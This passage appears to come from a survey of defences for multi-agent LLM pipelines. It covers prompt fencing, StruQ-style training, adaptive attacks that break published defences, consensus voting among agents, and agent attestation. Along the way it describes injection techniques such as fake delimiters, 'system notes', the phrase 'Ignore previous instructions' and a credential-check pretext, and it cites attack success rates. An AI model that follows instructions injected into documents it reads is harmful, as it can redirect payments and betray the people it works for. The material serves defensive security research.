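5. The model reads the fenced text and is supposed to follow only the instructions in trusted fences. The gateway can strip out the signatures first, since the model has no use for them.

In the invoice pipeline, the clerk's request would be in a trusted fence and the PDF's text in an untrusted one. An attacker might hide a closing tag and a fake trusted fence in the PDF. Peh tried this attack once, with a made-up signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt. An attacker could presumably block an invoice by planting a broken fence in it, but Peh leaves denial of service out of the threat model.

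The first four steps are ordinary programming, and the fifth depends on the model. Because current models have no training on fences, Peh simulated that training by adding a list of rules to the start of the prompt, such as never to treat untrusted content as commands. Peh then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half the reviews ended with a false end-of-review marker and a "system note" containing an instruction to give a score of 100.

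| Model | Successful attacks without fences | Successful attacks with fences and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

Fencing added only 2.24 milliseconds per request, or 0.043% of the total running time.

The signatures probably had nothing to do with this large drop. None of the 300 attacks tried to forge a fence, so unsigned labels would presumably have worked just as well. The unfenced prompts also lacked the rules about ignoring commands, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fences from the effect of the rules. Zero successes in 300 independent tries would normally suggest a true success rate below about 1%, but all the attacks used much the same trick, so that estimate would apply only to this trick. Peh calls the results a proof of concept and notes that the experiment did not cover attacks through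 retrieved documents, which is how the altered invoice works.

An attacker could also write a slightly misspelt trusted fence inside the invoice. The gateway recognises only the exact tag, so it treats the misspelt one as ordinary characters in a correctly signed untrusted segment and lets it through. The model may still treat it as a real boundary.

### Training the model to respect the boundary

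Chen and colleagues tested such imitations on StruQ, a system that trains the model to respect its delimiters. A front-end program receives the instructions and the data separately, deletes from the data any string that would turn into a reserved token, and then joins the two with those tokens. It repeats the deletion until no such string is left, because removing one can bring the halves of another together. An outsider therefore cannot forge the boundary. Within a single machine, this serves the same purpose as Peh's signatures without any cryptography. Signatures become useful when marked text travels between machines.

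The researchers then fine-tuned two open models on a modified set of training examples. They left half of the examples unchanged, along with any that had no data portion. In the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, sometimes preceded by a fake delimiter and a fake answer to the first instruction. The correct output always answered only the instruction in the proper place.

They tested the models on 208 tasks, mostly by adding an order to print "Hacked!" to the data:

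| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake answer with near-miss delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Injection tailored by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Suffix optimized with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

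StruQ's training made near-miss delimiters almost harmless while reducing the quality of the models' ordinary answers little or not at all. It was much less effective against attacks that a program had optimized for the task. Some of these attacks need access to the model's internals, but others do not. Chen and colleagues state that StruQ is not yet fully secure.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced several months later, extends the idea to more than two levels. According to Chen and colleagues, it distinguishes system messages, user messages and tool outputs, and OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a now-common recipe for this training, in which developers give untrusted data its own message type, insert a simulated injection into it, and fine-tune the model to respond securely.

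Other designs change how the model processes the marked text. StruQ does this to a small extent, because each reserved token has its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The embedding for the instruction marker starts as a copy of the one for the word "instruction" and changes during training. Peh suggests that future models could also use the trust ratings to adjust their attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others.

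Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025) propose a similar approach in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Their system keeps a ledger of where each image or piece of text came from and how much to trust it, and uses it to mask low-trust material before the model processes that material. They report that the influence of such material on the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on their scale. But the trust scores come from a classifier that looks for signs of an injection, so they are partly guesses about the content. An attention mask also requires access to the model's internals, which a company does not have if it uses the model through an ordinary API, as one version of their prototype does.

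All these schemes need someone to decide which mark each message gets, and derived prompts make this difficult. The reader agent has to treat the planner's message as an instruction, or it would do nothing. If the planner has copied a sentence from an invoice into that message, the sentence is promoted from tool output to instruction. Peh's middle rating might suit such messages, but the rules in the experiment cover only trusted and untrusted fences. A program could fence a copied sentence separately, but if the planner paraphrases it, no distinct passage remains to fence. Systems that track data through the whole pipeline try to solve this problem.

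Even if the reader always obeyed only marked text, the payment to the paper merchant would not be protected. The reader's job is to report the account number on the invoice. If it treated the entire PDF as data, it would ignore a hidden order to skip the checker, but it could still report the attacker's account number because that number is in the PDF's text.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

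A gateway can verify a signature exactly, and an attacker without the key cannot feasibly forge one. A model, by contrast, learns to respect labels from its training or its prompt. It may respect them under every attack the developers tried and still fail when an attack is worded differently, so the important evidence comes from people who deliberately search for wording that succeeds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output. Many developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence they face. In their search method, a language model rewrites candidate injections, a program scores the results, and the best candidates go into the next round. In another, the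 attacking model is trained on its successes. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Three of them rely on marking or emphasising the trusted text:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to attend to it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
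| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |

Spotlighting is the closest of these to Peh's experiment, since both mark the text and explain the marks in the prompt. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on it. One injection that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a credential check that the agent had to complete before carrying out the user's request. The injection did not challenge the user's authority, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help.

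The attack succeeded against StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested, usually by imitating a system message in ordinary words. The attacker didn't need the reserved tokens, so the front end's filter had nothing to remove.

Data Sentinel, a defence that relies on a secret key, was no more reliable. It asks a model to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. The idea is that an injection would distract the model from doing so. The attackers got past this in every case without knowing the key, by redefining the task in a way that avoided detection. FATH and Signed-Prompt, which were not among the 12 defences tested, also assume that an attacker who lacks the secret can't get the model to act as if he had it.

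These results have limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in many cases, detailed feedback. They warn that the rates are not comparable across defences because each test used a different setup. A fraudster who sends one invoice to a company sees very little of what happens to it, though he can practise on the same model if it is publicly available. Prompt Fencing came out a month later, so it was not tested either. But its signatures would not have stopped these attacks, because the injected text never needs to leave the untrusted segment.

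Later studies found the same weakness, though not always to the same degree. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

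*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is easier than checking whether an account number is right, so this result may not carry over to every task. But it supports putting a check outside the model, even if the model has been trained to obey only marked text.

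One response is to train on harder attacks. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on injections designed by hand or generated from templates, and proposes generating examples that come closer to fooling the model. Experience with image recognition partly supports this approach. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only adversarial training that made image recognition models meaningfully robust optimized the attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

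### Success rates in 2026

The leading commercial models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

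If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded about 98% of the time within 20 tries. The actual success rate rose much more slowly over repeated attempts, which suggests that some targets failed quickly while others resisted every attack. An average can therefore hide a few weak points that an attacker only has to find once.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its system card, gives results from 19 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6, and the rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. These figures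 are higher than the zero for Opus 4.6, but the tests probably differ in difficulty, so readers can learn little about which model is safer by comparing system cards.

How an attack reaches the model still matters. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers wrote to it directly in a chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and external content, which is how agents in a pipeline get most of their input. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

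These figures measure a model's training as a whole, sometimes together with separate safeguards, so they don't isolate the effect of marking. They also cover only the attacks the testers tried. An attack success rate of 0.1% across 19 scenarios gives no assurance that a model will resist a new wording in an invoice. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predates all of these models, but his doubts about a complete fix still apply.

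## The case for running several agents and taking a vote

Training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction but doesn't eliminate the risk. Some researchers therefore propose running several agents on the same step and letting them vote, as Lamport and colleagues intended for processors. In the invoice pipeline, the company could run four checkers instead of one and pay only if at least three approve the same account. Four is the smallest group that can tolerate one traitor without signatures.

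*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as crash faults, "incorrect but not adversarial", and so uses 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faults instead of 3f + 1. The term is inexact, because a crashed computer sends nothing, while a mistaken agent sends a wrong answer. But f + 1 correct agents still outvote f wrong ones if a trusted program collects and counts the votes. A company's own software could do this, and signatures would stop one agent from voting in another's name. Byzantine protocols become necessary when there is no single program that everyone trusts, for instance when the agents belong to different companies.

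### Voting with and without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. In BlockAgents, workers write answers and evaluators judge them. The first evaluator to build a valid block of assessments for a blockchain becomes the leader. After several rounds of debate, the block needs votes from a majority of the evaluators. Trusted MultiLLMN changes its leader every round. Each follower votes for the leader's answer only if it rates that answer above its own. Votes count in proportion to an agent's reputation, and an answer needs two thirds of the total weight to pass.

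In both systems, the honest agents must hold enough votes to reach the threshold on their own. A dishonest leader can't get a bad answer accepted, but it can waste a round, and rounds are slow when every vote requires a call to a language model. Jo and Park also object that a leader's mediocre answer can win if enough of the voters have worse ones.

Jo and Park's own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. All the workers answer the question in parallel, and every evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their scores and choose the answer with the highest combined score. Agents sign their messages, and a broadcast protocol prevents a worker from giving different answers to different evaluators. The design needs an honest majority among the workers and among the evaluators, and messages must arrive within a known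 time.

Each evaluator combines the scores by computing their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. A few extreme scores move it much less than they move an average. In one of Jo and Park's examples, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a dishonest one gave it 0. The average would have been 78.9, but the combined score was 88.2.

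On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. It took about 221 seconds to reach a decision no matter how many agents were dishonest, while the delay in the leader-based systems grew with each dishonest leader. But these comparisons favour DecentLLMs. Instead of running the two voting systems in full, Jo and Park assumed that the leader's answer would be the worst one that could still attract enough votes, and that dishonest leaders would come one after another.

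In another test, Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The system still picked a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it picked the dishonest worker's answer, even though honest evaluators outnumbered dishonest ones eight to seven. The attack was also easy to spot, because the dishonest workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Even the honest evaluators were unreliable judges of ordinary mistakes. In the same example, one wrong answer scored 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6.

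### Groups that fail to agree on a number

In the systems above, ordinary code counts the votes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether language models can reach agreement by talking to each other. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if the honest agents all hold the same number and one of them started with it.

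The researchers first ran the game 600 times without any dishonest agents. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only some prompts mentioned that malicious agents might be present.

| Runs without dishonest agents | Successful agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible traitors | 59.1% |
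| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

An ordinary program could solve this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The models often ran out of time before agreeing, and merely warning them about traitors made agreement less likely.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, making between a ninth and a third of the group dishonest. They ran each combination 25 times and report that even one dishonest agent caused the success rate to collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. In a pipeline that pays only when the agents agree, dishonest agents would therefore block payments more often than misdirect them.

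Signatures would not have helped, because the simulation already prevented agents from forging identities, dropping messages or telling different things to different agents. The rules may explain some of the timeouts. With four dishonest agents among twelve, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop. One version of the prompt also told honest agents that every agent must propose the same number, and a single dishonest agent can prevent that forever. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so larger ones might do better, and the researchers tried only one dishonest strategy.

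### Discarding the extremes

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) repeated the game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and added a filter from the older theory. Before an agent sees the others' proposals, ordinary code sorts them and removes the B lowest and the B highest, where B is the number of dishonest agents. With 15 honest agents, a suitable algorithm can tolerate up to seven dishonest ones. In ten runs of each setup, the unfiltered group agreed 70% of the time with no dishonest agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With the filter, it agreed in every run with two or four dishonest agents.

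The filter also worked when it removed more values than necessary. Anand and Pappas set it to discard six values at each end when there were four, two or no dishonest agents, and the group agreed in every run. A company therefore needs only an upper bound on the number of dishonest agents. But the dishonest agents in these tests did not know about the filter and were told to push towards 0 or 50. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who stays within the honest agents' range could evade it.

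The filter can also work when each agent hears from only some of the others, provided that the network has enough connections. For any B agents set aside as suspects and any two separate groups chosen from the rest, at least one group must contain an agent that receives messages from at least B + 1 unsuspected agents outside its group. That agent will still hear from outside after discarding B values, so the two groups can't disagree permanently. On a densely connected network that met this condition, the filter made little difference because the agents usually agreed without it.

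Trimming suits quantities such as an invoice total, but there is no sensible middle value between two account numbers.

### Weighing confidence

When answers have no natural order, an agent can give more weight to the agents that seem most reliable. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CP-WBFT. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, either by stating a number or through a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Agents adopt a neighbour's answer if its confidence is higher than their own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

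Zheng and colleagues report that with the classifier, the group gave the right answer every time, even when six of its seven agents were faulty. The faulty agents were weaker models that made mistakes rather than lying, so this result doesn't necessarily break the one-third bound. The researchers used only ten problems per task, and chose ones that strong models solve and weak models often don't. Under those conditions, confidence is a good sign of which agent is right.

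Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when dishonest agents give wrong answers and report a confidence of 1.0. In their own system, Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, nobody relies on a sender's confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs with its own model.
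3. It discards up to F neighbours' answers, starting with the lowest, if they score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the process repeats.

At most F of any reliable agent's neighbours may be dishonest or wrong, and the network must meet a connection condition similar to the one for trimming. The table shows how often most of the honest agents got the right answer when every agent could reach every other.

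| Test | Agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 dishonest | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 dishonest | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 dishonest | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics contest | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 dishonest | 10.0% | 93.3% |

An agent's self-reported confidence is clearly unsafe to rely on if the agent may lie. But the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got every problem right before they exchanged any messages. Talking to the others lowered their score by almost 7 points under SAC and 90 under CP-WBFT. SAC limited the loss, but a company with four such agents would have done better to count their first answers. Weaker agents, however, often gained from the discussion.

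SAC also requires many model calls. With seven agents and six rounds, each question takes 91. Lee and colleagues note that they tested only one kind of dishonest behaviour, on questions whose answers anyone could check. An overconfident agent could also discard correct answers and stay wrong.

The designs differ in whom they need to trust and in whether they use signatures:

| Design | Who must be honest | Signed messages |
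|---|---|---|
| Leader with majority vote (BlockAgents) | Most evaluators | Yes, through the blockchain |
| Rotating leader (Trusted MultiLLMN) | Agents with two thirds of the voting weight | Yes, through the blockchain |
| Scoring without a leader (DecentLLMs) | Most workers and most evaluators | Yes |
| Trimming extreme values | More than two thirds of the agents, if all are connected | No, but the network identifies senders |
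| Reported confidence (CP-WBFT) | Every agent, when it reports its confidence | No |
| Scoring one's neighbours (SAC) | All but F of each agent's neighbours, who must also be competent | No |

### Agreement on text

Free-text votes are also hard to count, because agreement protocols and signatures compare values byte by byte. If one checker writes "the account matches the register" and another writes "the register lists the same account", they agree, but their messages have different hashes, and a program that counts identical messages will treat them as votes for different answers.

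Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol to certify agreement on meaning. Each agent submits a verdict, the evidence it used and its reasoning. The protocol takes the most common verdict and converts the texts behind it into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. There are three possible outcomes:

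- If at least 2f + 1 of these texts are close enough, it computes a central point, rounds it and hashes it. The agents sign the hash, which certifies both the verdict and its approximate meaning.
- If the texts are too far apart but the verdict has 2f + 1 supporters and a lead over the next one, the agents sign only the verdict.
- Otherwise the protocol stops without a decision.

With ten agents, of whom two may be dishonest, a certificate needs five signatures. At least three of them must come from honest agents.

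Xu and colleagues prove that comparing meanings cannot settle more cases than a signed majority vote with the same guarantee. Comparing meanings guarantees that the verdict is the honest agents' choice only if the group with similar texts has more than (n + f)/2 members, which means at least seven of the ten agents here. At most three agents can then support another verdict, so the winner leads by at least four votes. A plain vote gives the same guarantee whenever the lead exceeds f = 2. Of 50 fact-checking tasks, the two methods settled the same ones.

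Their first version also had a flaw in its tie-break rule. In one task, five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Two dishonest agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at 5–5. The fixed tie-break favoured "support", so the protocol certified the verdict of the honest minority with five valid signatures. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this.

The meaning check also failed to catch bad reasoning. Xu and colleagues had attackers vote with the honest majority while corrupting the argument, for instance by widening a claim beyond the evidence. In all ten tasks of a small test, the certified text included their corrupted reasoning. The honest agents' texts varied more than the attacks did, so no limit could accept the honest texts and still reject the attacks. A tenth of the honest texts were more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while typical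 attacks were 0.58 to 0.85 radians away and the protocol's limit was 0.65.

A simple comparison of vocabulary worked better than the embeddings. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest texts, it caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, while the embeddings caught 0% to 8%. It also gives the same result on every computer, which the signed hashes require. But Xu and colleagues warn that it can certify agreement among ten agents that all made the same unsupported claim, and an attacker could copy the honest agents' words while changing how those words relate to each other.

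Limiting agents' answers to six words or fewer helped most. The typical distance between an honest answer and the centre fell from 0.430 to 0.020, while the attacks stayed about as far from the centre as before. A program can compare answers this short just by checking whether the strings match. The invoice checkers should therefore vote on a supplier number and an account number, not on a paragraph of explanation.

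### Four checkers and one poisoned invoice

All these designs tolerate only a limited number of faulty agents, and a single document can compromise more than that. Hidden text in the paper merchant's PDF reaches all four checkers if they all read it. If we count every fooled checker as a traitor, there may be four traitors and no guarantee. If we instead count them as loyal, since they run the right software with the right keys, strong consensus requires them to adopt the proposal they share, which is to pay the attacker.

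The agreement theorems hold whatever the cause of the faults, as long as there are no more than m of them. Independence matters when someone estimates how likely it is that the group will stay within that limit. Suppose that an altered invoice fools any one checker 5% of the time, and that the payment needs three approvals out of four. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that at least three fail is

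4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.00048

or about one altered invoice in 2,080. Four checkers would then be about 100 times as safe as one.

Now suppose the failures have a shared cause. The hidden text in 5% of altered invoices fools this model every time, and the text in the others never does. Each checker still fails 5% of the time, but they all fail on the same invoices, so the other three checkers catch nothing that the first one misses.

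The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each checker still fails 5% of the time, but 1% of altered invoices fool every checker and the remaining failures are independent. The attacker then gets paid about 1% of the time.

| Cause of the failures | One checker fails | Three of four fail | Five of seven fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5% | 0.048% | 0.0006% |
| 1% of invoices fool every checker | 5% | 1.03% | 1.00% |
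| 5% of invoices fool every checker | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last column shows a group large enough to tolerate two traitors. Adding checkers almost eliminates the independent failures but does not reduce the shared ones. In the middle row, the correlation between two checkers' failures is only about 0.19, yet the risk is 21 times what it would be if they failed independently.

### How often models fail together

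Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so a panel of the best available models may be less diverse than it seems.

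*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These correlations are based on how far forecasts miss, so they don't fit directly into the invoice calculation, but the models' errors are far from independent.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

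These studies measured honest mistakes. Voting gives less protection against an attacker if text that fools one model also fools the others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks that worked on GPT-5, which was harder to fool, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39.1% of the time.

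*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, from a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

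Suppose the company uses four different models and the attacker has found text that fools the most robust one. To get three approvals, the text must also fool at least two of the other three. If it has an independent 44% chance of fooling each of them, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time, and if that chance is 81%, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time, so the hard part is fooling the first model.

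### Different models and different evidence

Mixing models helps against an attacker who can test attacks only on weak ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks optimized on small open models did not carry over to frontier models such as GPT-5. But anyone can buy access to most frontier models, so a determined attacker can test attacks on those too.

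The panel's security also depends on the voting rule. If the payment needs all four approvals, the attacker has to fool every model, so the panel is at least as hard to fool as its most robust member. Requiring unanimous approval also causes more false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of genuine invoices and these errors are independent, the panel will block about 19% of genuine invoices.

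He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, build diversity into the rules of the vote. Their system reviews changes that an agent wants to make to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a database to the internet. It selects reviewers with different models and different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each reviewer signs its vote together with hashes of the proposed change and the evidence, so nobody can reuse the vote for another change. A program carries out the change only if:

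- the weighted approvals exceed a threshold, which is higher for riskier changes
- no two reviewers' past errors are too closely correlated, with a stricter limit for riskier changes
- no reviewer in a critical role has objected with high confidence.

The program also repeats the reviewer selection itself, to prevent anyone from presenting a hand-picked panel. In tests on 500 scenarios, excluding ambiguous ones, the system approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer. Reviews typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds.

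This is a large improvement, but the correlation limit depends on past cases. Reviewers that have rarely made the same honest mistake may still all be fooled by a new injection. He and Yu suggest including simulated attacks in the estimates, though these cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. They also acknowledge that instructions hidden in the evidence could take over the reviewers, and they do not guarantee that an approved change is safe.

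Giving the agents different evidence addresses the shared cause more directly. In He and Yu's system, trusted software fetches the data that each reviewer's role allows it to see, but all the reviewers still read the same proposal and evidence from the agent proposing the change. The invoice pipeline could go further by giving one checker only the account number in the proposed payment and the merchant's entry in the supplier register, not the PDF. The hidden text could not reach this checker, because an account number in a fixed format has no room for an instruction. With a veto, the checker could stop the payment on its own. Ordinary code could compare the two account numbers without a language model, but the veto is only useful if the register's entry comes from a source the attacker has not also reached.

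## The case for attesting agents, models and tools

A vote among checkers is useful only if the company knows who is voting. If the company rents one of its checkers from an outside firm, the payer needs some assurance before acting on an approval that the firm's agent sent it, and that the firm runs the model it promised and not a cheaper one. Supporters of attestation want every party in a pipeline to prove what it is, and on whose behalf it acts, before anyone relies on its messages.

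This involves four separate claims, and proving one of them does not prove the others:

| Claim | Example | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|
| This is agent X | The checker belongs to the outside firm | A signed description of the agent |
| It runs this code and this model | The checker runs the model named in the contract | A report signed by the processor |
| This model file or tool definition is unchanged | The register tool still has the description that the company approved | A signed list of hashes |
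| This user authorized this purchase | The clerk agreed to spend up to €600 on paper | A signed payment mandate |

### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents, including agents from different organisations. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), more than 100 technology companies support the project, and its first stable version came out in March 2026. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

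Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its name, skills, web addresses and login methods. Other agents' software reads the card before making contact, so anyone who can alter the card can redirect their messages. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two known attacks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In context poisoning, an attacker injects text into the card's descriptions, and that text enters the context of the agent that reads the card.

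A signature on the card exposes later changes. The same card can be laid out in many ways, so the signer first converts it to a standard form by sorting the fields, removing unnecessary spaces and leaving out the signature itself. For example,

{"skills": [], "name": "Checker"}

becomes

{"name":"Checker","skills":[]}

The signer then signs this text and adds a label for the key. The recipient repeats the conversion and checks the signature.

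The signer can also add a web address where recipients can fetch the public key. But an impostor can sign a false card with their own key and give that key's address, and the check will succeed. Ghumare therefore warns that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish who the signer is. The recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A trusted organisation could also sign a card that contains injected text.

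The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing agent cards optional. It recommends, but does not require, that recipients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. Agent frameworks may leave both signing and verification to the developer, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains for one framework. Many providers have yet to meet version 1.0 of the specification, let alone sign their cards. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that publish a card, and only 258 of those cards conform to that version.

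The card's signature does not cover the messages that follow. A2A relies on ordinary web security for these, so the outside checker can tell that a request came from the company's planner but not that the clerk was behind it. Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this problem when it moved three specialist agents behind A2A. Its engineers, who would choose A2A again, report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer.

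A February 2026 draft at the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, would bind each card to a key that the agent must prove it holds. It would also let an agent reveal only the skills relevant to a particular client. The draft is not yet a standard.

### What a processor can prove about its software

An agent's key shows who operates the agent, but not which software or model the operator has installed. Remote attestation can provide evidence of what is installed. Many recent server processors have a protected mode that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the server's administrators cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes a setup for language models in which Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine and Nvidia's confidential mode protects data while the GPU processes it.

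Before it sends an invoice to the outside checker, the company could ask for evidence in the following way:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor and issues a certificate for a signing key that depends on it.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads. Each program then hashes the next component before running it, and the processor adds the result to a running value R: Rₙ₊₁ = H(Rₙ ‖ H(component)).
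3. The start-up software does the same with the files that hold the model's weights.
4. The company's verifier sends a fresh random number, and the virtual machine creates a key pair for the connection.
5. The processor signs R together with the random number and the new public key. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
6. The verifier checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and compares the reported values with the ones it expects.
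7. If everything matches, the company opens an encrypted connection to the new public key and sends the invoice.

The random number prevents the firm from sending an old report, and the public key in the report prevents the firm from presenting evidence from one machine while handling the invoices on another. Software can add to R but cannot set it back, so a program that starts later cannot erase the evidence of an earlier one.

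The processor does not hash the model's weights unless the start-up software instructs it to, so a report may cover the program but not the model. The verifier also needs to know which hashes to expect. Anyone can hash the published files of an open model. For a closed model, the provider would have to publish a hash, and the company would have to trust the provider or an auditor about which model that hash belongs to.

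### The cost of protected inference

Producing an attestation report takes little time, and a machine may need to do it only once per connection. Most of the slowdown comes from running the model in protected mode. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that protected mode reduced throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPUs by 4% to 8%, and by less as the inputs and batches grew.

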